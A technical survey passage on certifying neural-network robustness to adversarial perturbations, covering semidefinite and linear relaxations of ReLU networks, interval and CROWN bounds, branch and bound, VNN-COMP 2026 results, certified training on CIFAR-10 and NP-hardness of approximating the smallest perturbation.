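Suppose the input a of a ReLU unit lies between s and t, with s < 0 < t. In the relaxation, a and z become vectors, and their components along a fixed unit vector e stand for their values. The equation z(z − a) = 0 makes the vector z perpendicular to z − a, so z lies on the sphere that has the vector a as a diameter. The highest point of that sphere in the direction e is at (a + ‖a‖)/2, where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector. The range of a limits this length, which gives

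z ≤ ½(a + √((s + t)a − st)).

Linear programs use a simpler bound. The graph of ReLU is convex, so between s and t it lies below the straight line that joins its two ends:

z ≤ t(a − s)/(t − s).

Together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a, this line encloses a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph. At a = 0 the true value of z is 0, but for s = −1 and t = 3 the triangle allows values up to 0.75 and the semidefinite relaxation allows values up to 0.87. For a single neuron, the two upper bounds agree when s = −t, and otherwise the triangle is tighter.

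### What the matrix captures

The advantage appears with two neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues use the example

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs between −ε and ε, and maximise z₁ + z₂. The true maximum is 2ε. The triangles give 3ε, because at x = (ε, 0) they let each unit reach 1.5ε without regard to the other.

In the semidefinite relaxation, a unit can exceed its true value only if its input vector is longer than that vector's component along e. The two input vectors are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and their squared lengths sum to 2(‖x₁‖² + ‖x₂‖²), which is at most 4ε². The units cannot both reach 1.5ε, because that would require the squared lengths to sum to 8ε². The bound therefore falls to (1 + √2)ε ≈ 2.41ε.

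The gap between the linear and semidefinite bounds grows with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues consider one hidden layer with d inputs, m units and random weights of ±1, and maximise the sum of the units over a box of radius 1 around zero. The linear program gives a bound of at least md/2, because the triangle relaxation allows every unit to reach half its maximum at once at the centre of the box. The semidefinite program gives a bound that is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m = d, the ratio between the two bounds therefore grows at least in proportion to √d.

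The triangle inequalities are linear in the entries of P, so adding them to the semidefinite program gives a bound at least as tight as either relaxation alone.

### Results on MNIST

For a deep network, the program repeats the ReLU constraints at every layer. It also needs a range for each hidden unit, which Raghunathan and colleagues compute by interval arithmetic from the previous layer's ranges. Without these ranges, the program failed to certify more than 90% of images.

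They tested three networks at ε = 0.1 on 1,000 MNIST images. The table gives the share of images for which PGD found a successful attack and the share that each method failed to certify. The gradient bound is the two-layer certificate from their earlier paper.

| Network | PGD error | Semidefinite program | Linear program | Gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, trained with the gradient bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
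| Two layers, trained with the linear program | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Four layers, trained with PGD | 9% | 18% | 100% | not applicable |

The semidefinite program gave the best certificate on all three networks, even though none of them had been trained with it. The linear program works well only on a network trained to suit it, because the triangle relaxation is exact only for a unit that stays on or off throughout the box. On a typical image, 20% of the units switch in the network trained with the linear program, and 75% in the one trained with the gradient bound.

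For the four-layer network, accuracy under the PGD attack is nine percentage points higher than certified accuracy. After the attack, the correct class led by an average of 4.5 for certified images but only 1.2 for uncertified ones, so a stronger attack might make the network misclassify some of the uncertified images.

The obstacle is computing time. The four-layer network has 350 hidden units, so P has 1,135 rows, and solving each program took about 25 minutes on average on a four-core processor. At that rate, the whole MNIST test set would take 174 days.

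### When the relaxation is exact

*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studies a modified attack. The attacker must find the smallest Euclidean change to the input x̂ that brings the last hidden layer within a distance ρ of a target ẑ, rather than one that makes a wrong class win.

For one neuron, Zhang shows that the relaxed problem amounts to finding the point on a hyperbola nearest to x̂. The relaxation is exact when that point is on the hyperbola's axis. For example, when x̂ = −1, ẑ = 1 and ρ is between 0.5 and 1, the true smallest change is 2 − ρ, but the nearest point is off the axis and the relaxation gives only √(3(1 − ρ²)). At ρ = 0.6 the two values are 1.40 and 1.39, and at ρ = 0.9 they are 1.10 and 0.75. For the same x̂ and ẑ, the relaxation is exact when ρ is below 0.5.

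For one hidden layer with weight matrix W, the relaxation is exact if

ρ < ẑ_min/(2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wx̂ − ẑ‖∞ < ẑ_min²/(2ρκ),

where ẑ_min is the smallest entry of the target, ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of a vector, and κ = ‖W‖²‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞ measures how close the rows of W are to being dependent. The inverse exists only if the layer has no more units than inputs. With several layers, Zhang finds that the relaxation is usually loose, except in the trivial case where x̂ already meets the target.

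These conditions do not cover the usual attack, which is the limit as ρ and the target both go to infinity. The first condition requires the smallest entry of ẑ to exceed 2ρ, which is impossible in that limit because the length of ẑ is about ρ. Having only one hidden layer therefore does not guarantee an exact certificate.

### Making semidefinite certificates faster

In 2020, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues replaced the general-purpose solver with a first-order method on the dual. As with the two-layer penalty, any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound after a correction for one extreme eigenvalue. The Lanczos method estimates that eigenvalue from matrix-vector products, which forward and backward passes through the network compute without storing the matrix, so memory grows only linearly with the number of hidden units. On two networks not trained for certification, certified accuracy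 over the box rose from 1% to 88% on MNIST and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10.

Even so, *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes semidefinite methods as impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons. Its method uses a semidefinite relaxation only to improve a linear bound that takes much less computation, and adds one parameter per layer. The method applies to Euclidean balls.

For example, when the inputs x₁ and x₂ of two ReLU units lie in the ball of radius 1, the fast method encloses the ball in a box, where ReLU(x) ≤ ½x + ½, so the sum of the two units is at most ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1. But ReLU(x) = ½(x + |x|), and |x₁| + |x₂| is at most √2 on the ball, so the constant can be √2/2 ≈ 0.71 instead of 1. This lowers the bound on the sum from 1.71 to 1.41, which is the true maximum. With n units, the constant can shrink by a factor of up to √n.

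Chiu and colleagues tested each network on 200 images. The networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants. β-CROWN is a leading verifier based on linear bounds. The full semidefinite program keeps the whole matrix. Times are per image.

| Network and Euclidean radius | Accuracy under PGD | SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN | Product of layer norms | Full semidefinite program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
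| MNIST, small fully connected, 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 36% (302 s) | 29% | 53% (0.3 h) |
| MNIST, large convolutional, 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% (307 s) | 77% | Too slow |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 5% (289 s) | 47.5% | Too slow |

The CIFAR-10 network has 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. On the small network, the full program comes within one point of the PGD result, so SDP-CROWN sacrifices considerable tightness for speed. The largest box inside a Euclidean ball of radius 8/255 has ε = 0.14/255, so these results provide little information about the usual box. The improvement also comes from the shape of the ball, and an input set that is already a box does not need to be enclosed in one.

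### Interval and linear bounds

Most certified defences for the box use interval bounds or linear bounds. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. If the inputs of a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, the outputs of the linear map W have midpoints Wc and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP then applies ReLU to each end of each range. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

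Interval bounds do not account for any relation between units. Applying the map from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) twice gives (2x₁, 2x₂), so a half-width of ε becomes 2ε, but interval arithmetic doubles the half-width at each step and gives 4ε. After ten such layers, the true half-width is 32ε and the interval bound is 1,024ε.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of such cancellations. CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, works as follows:

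1. Compute a range for every hidden unit, one layer at a time.
2. For each unit whose range includes both signs, take the triangle's upper line and a lower line αa, where α is any number from 0 to 1.
3. Work backwards from the score difference. Substitute the upper line where a unit's coefficient is positive, and the lower line where it is negative.
4. At the input, this leaves a linear function that is never below the score difference in the box. Its maximum is its value at x plus ε‖g‖₁, where g is its list of slopes.

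The last step uses the same first-order formula as the fast gradient sign method, but takes its slopes from valid bounds instead of the gradient at x. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts every α by gradient steps. Chiu and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Hadi Salman and colleagues that, over a box, such bounds are essentially optimal among methods that relax each neuron separately. Tighter bounds require joint constraints on the neurons, as in the semidefinite program, or splitting.

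For the two-unit network from the last section, h(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the label at the input (1, −0.5) is safe for every ε below 0.5.

| Method | Certifies ε below |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.25 |
| Semidefinite bound from the weights alone | 0.414 |
| Linear bounds | 0.417 |
| Semidefinite program with ReLU constraints | 0.468 |
| Linear bounds with one split | 0.5 |

### Products in attention layers

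Transformers multiply together quantities that each depend on the input. An attention layer multiplies vectors called queries and keys to compute how much each part of the input draws on every other part. It then multiplies the resulting weights by a third set of vectors, called values.

The McCormick inequalities bound such products by planes. For x between l and u, and y between l′ and u′, they are:

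- xy ≤ u′x + ly − lu′;
- xy ≤ l′x + uy − ul′;
- xy ≥ l′x + ly − ll′;
- xy ≥ u′x + uy − uu′.

Linear bound propagation replaces each product with one of these planes, or a weighted average of two, just as it replaces each ReLU with lines. The error of the first plane is (x − l)(u′ − y), which is at most the product of the two ranges' widths. In the first attention layer, halving ε roughly halves both widths, so the maximum error falls to about a quarter. In later layers, the widths include the errors of all the earlier bounds.

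Certified transformers are still small. *VNN-COMP*, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, includes two vision transformers, one with two layers and one with three, each with about 70,000 parameters. They classify 59.78% and 62.21% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The task is to certify images at ε = 1/255.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can remove the error of a ReLU unit by treating positive and negative inputs to the unit as separate cases, since the unit is linear in each. In the two-unit network at ε = 0.45, linear bounds allow h to reach 0.10, so they fail to certify the input. Only the unit with input x₁ + x₂ can change sign. When x₁ + x₂ is positive, h equals 2x₂ and is at most −0.10. When it is negative, h equals x₂ − x₁ and is at most −0.60. Because h is negative in both cases, the input is safe.

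A network with n units that can change sign may have 2ⁿ cases, so the verifier splits a case only when its bound is inconclusive. β-CROWN adds a multiplier for each split, which lets a graphics card bound many cases at once by linear propagation. Most leading verifiers combine this kind of search with an attack that looks for counterexamples.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the July 2026 competition. The main track had 24 sets of problems with 3,373 instances. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150.

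| Verifier | Score, out of 2,400 | Instances solved | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 | 1,639 |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 1,551 | 544 |

α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD and then α-CROWN with no splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner's 1,182, but proved only about a quarter as many properties. Vibecheck came second after a two-month development with the coding agent Claude Code.

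These totals include many easy instances. A harder set contains 60 images for six classifiers trained to be certifiable, including some that α,β-CROWN had failed to decide in 1,000 seconds. On this set, α,β-CROWN solved 63.3% and Vibecheck 55.0%, while SuperSimple proved nothing.

Rounding also limits what a proof guarantees, because many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network uses finite precision. Ladner and colleagues therefore ran every counterexample through one fixed implementation, but they note that borderline cases may still change with the details of the computation.

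### Why looser bounds train better networks

Training against interval bounds has often produced networks with better certificates than training against linear bounds, even though linear bounds are tighter. Melis and colleagues summarise two explanations.

Nikola Jovanović and colleagues attribute the result to optimisation, since tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to minimise. For example, CROWN's usual rule for the lower line sets α to 1 if t exceeds |s| and to 0 otherwise, so a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump, and the gradient does not capture the jump. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights.

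Yuhao Mao and colleagues found that interval training makes a network's interval bounds tight, which training with other relaxations does not do. For two linear layers, the interval bound is exact when all paths from an input to an output have the same sign, so their contributions do not cancel. Training can favour such weights, but this restricts what the network can learn and lowers its clean accuracy.

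Recent methods therefore rely less on interval bounds. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the PGD loss and the interval loss. SABR computes interval bounds only on a small box around an adversarial example. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the PGD loss with a term that makes the network match an adversarially trained teacher. None of these objectives is a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, so the guarantee comes from running a verifier after training.

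The teacher's results show why the interval term is needed. At 2/255, the teacher had 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student had 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.08% certified accuracy.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table combines the comparison by Melis and colleagues with the MTL-IBP networks that Ladner and colleagues describe. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

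| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP, earlier benchmark | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| MTL-IBP, networks in VNN-COMP 2026 | 83.54% / 66.04% | 57.19% / 35.49% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% |

At 2/255, newer training methods have raised certified accuracy by about ten points over interval bounds alone, but at 8/255 the gain for ReLU networks is about half a point. SortNet does better at 8/255 because its architecture guarantees that no score changes by more than the largest change in any input coordinate. An image is therefore certified, without any relaxation, if its top score exceeds the next highest by more than 2ε. In 2023, Thomas Altstidl and colleagues improved on the best result at 8/255 by 1.39 points, using extra training images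 from a generative model.

At the larger radius, 8/255, a perfect verifier could add less than one point to the AD-CERT network's certified accuracy, because the network's accuracy under AutoAttack is only 36.69%. Most of the loss of accuracy occurs in training, with clean accuracy falling from 73.55% for the teacher to 53.69% for the student. Large-scale adversarial training reaches 74% under AutoAttack at the same radius, roughly twice the certified figure.

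Verification matters more at 2/255. A wider version of the competition's MTL-IBP network has 60.28% certified accuracy, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on another 14.33% of the test images, some of which may be robust.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that much of the reported progress came from uneven tuning. They tuned four methods automatically with the same budget and compared them across the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. With better settings, CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that mixes linear and interval bounds, gained nearly six points of clean accuracy at 2/255. At 8/255, all four methods, including plain interval training, performed about equally well.

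Researchers commonly tune these methods on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to make their results comparable. When they tuned on separate validation images, every trade-off curve was worse. Published certified accuracies, though valid for the test images, therefore probably overstate what the same training would achieve on new ones.

### Approximating the smallest perturbation

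A certified radius is a lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. In 2018, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this size within a factor of 0.99 ln n for every ReLU network with n neurons. This limits how tight a certified radius computed in polynomial time can be. The result is for size measured by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates.

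The proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a given list so that every element belongs to a chosen set. A simple network shows the connection:

1. Give each set j an input xⱼ that starts at 0.
2. Use two ReLU units to compute a value yⱼ that stays at 0 until xⱼ is almost 1, then rises steeply to 1.
3. For each element, add the unit ReLU(1 − Σyⱼ), where the sum runs over the sets that contain the element. The unit is zero only if the sum is at least 1.
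4. Let the attacker win when all these element units are zero.

Each set the attacker uses requires a change of almost exactly 1, so the smallest total change is almost exactly the size of the smallest cover. Approximating set cover within a factor slightly below the logarithm of the number of elements is NP-hard. The network also has units for the sets, so the factor in this simple version is a constant times ln n instead of 0.99 ln n.

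The construction says nothing about the box, because an attacker who can change every coordinate by 1 can choose all the sets at once. A different network settles that case. Take a logical formula in which every clause has three literals, and give each variable an input that starts at ½. Add two kinds of penalty, both of which ReLU units can compute:

- for each variable, the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1;
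- for each clause, ReLU(1 − the sum of its literals), where a literal is xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ.

The attacker wins if the penalties sum to less than 0.1, or if x₁ exceeds some huge number R. If the formula has a solution, a radius of ½ is enough. If it has none, rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 leaves some clause unsatisfied, so the penalties never fall below 0.1 and the attacker needs a radius of more than R − ½. Since R can be arbitrarily large, approximating the smallest box radius within any constant factor is NP-hard. The same argument works for total change, so the hardness there too extends beyond the logarithmic factor in Weng's theorem.
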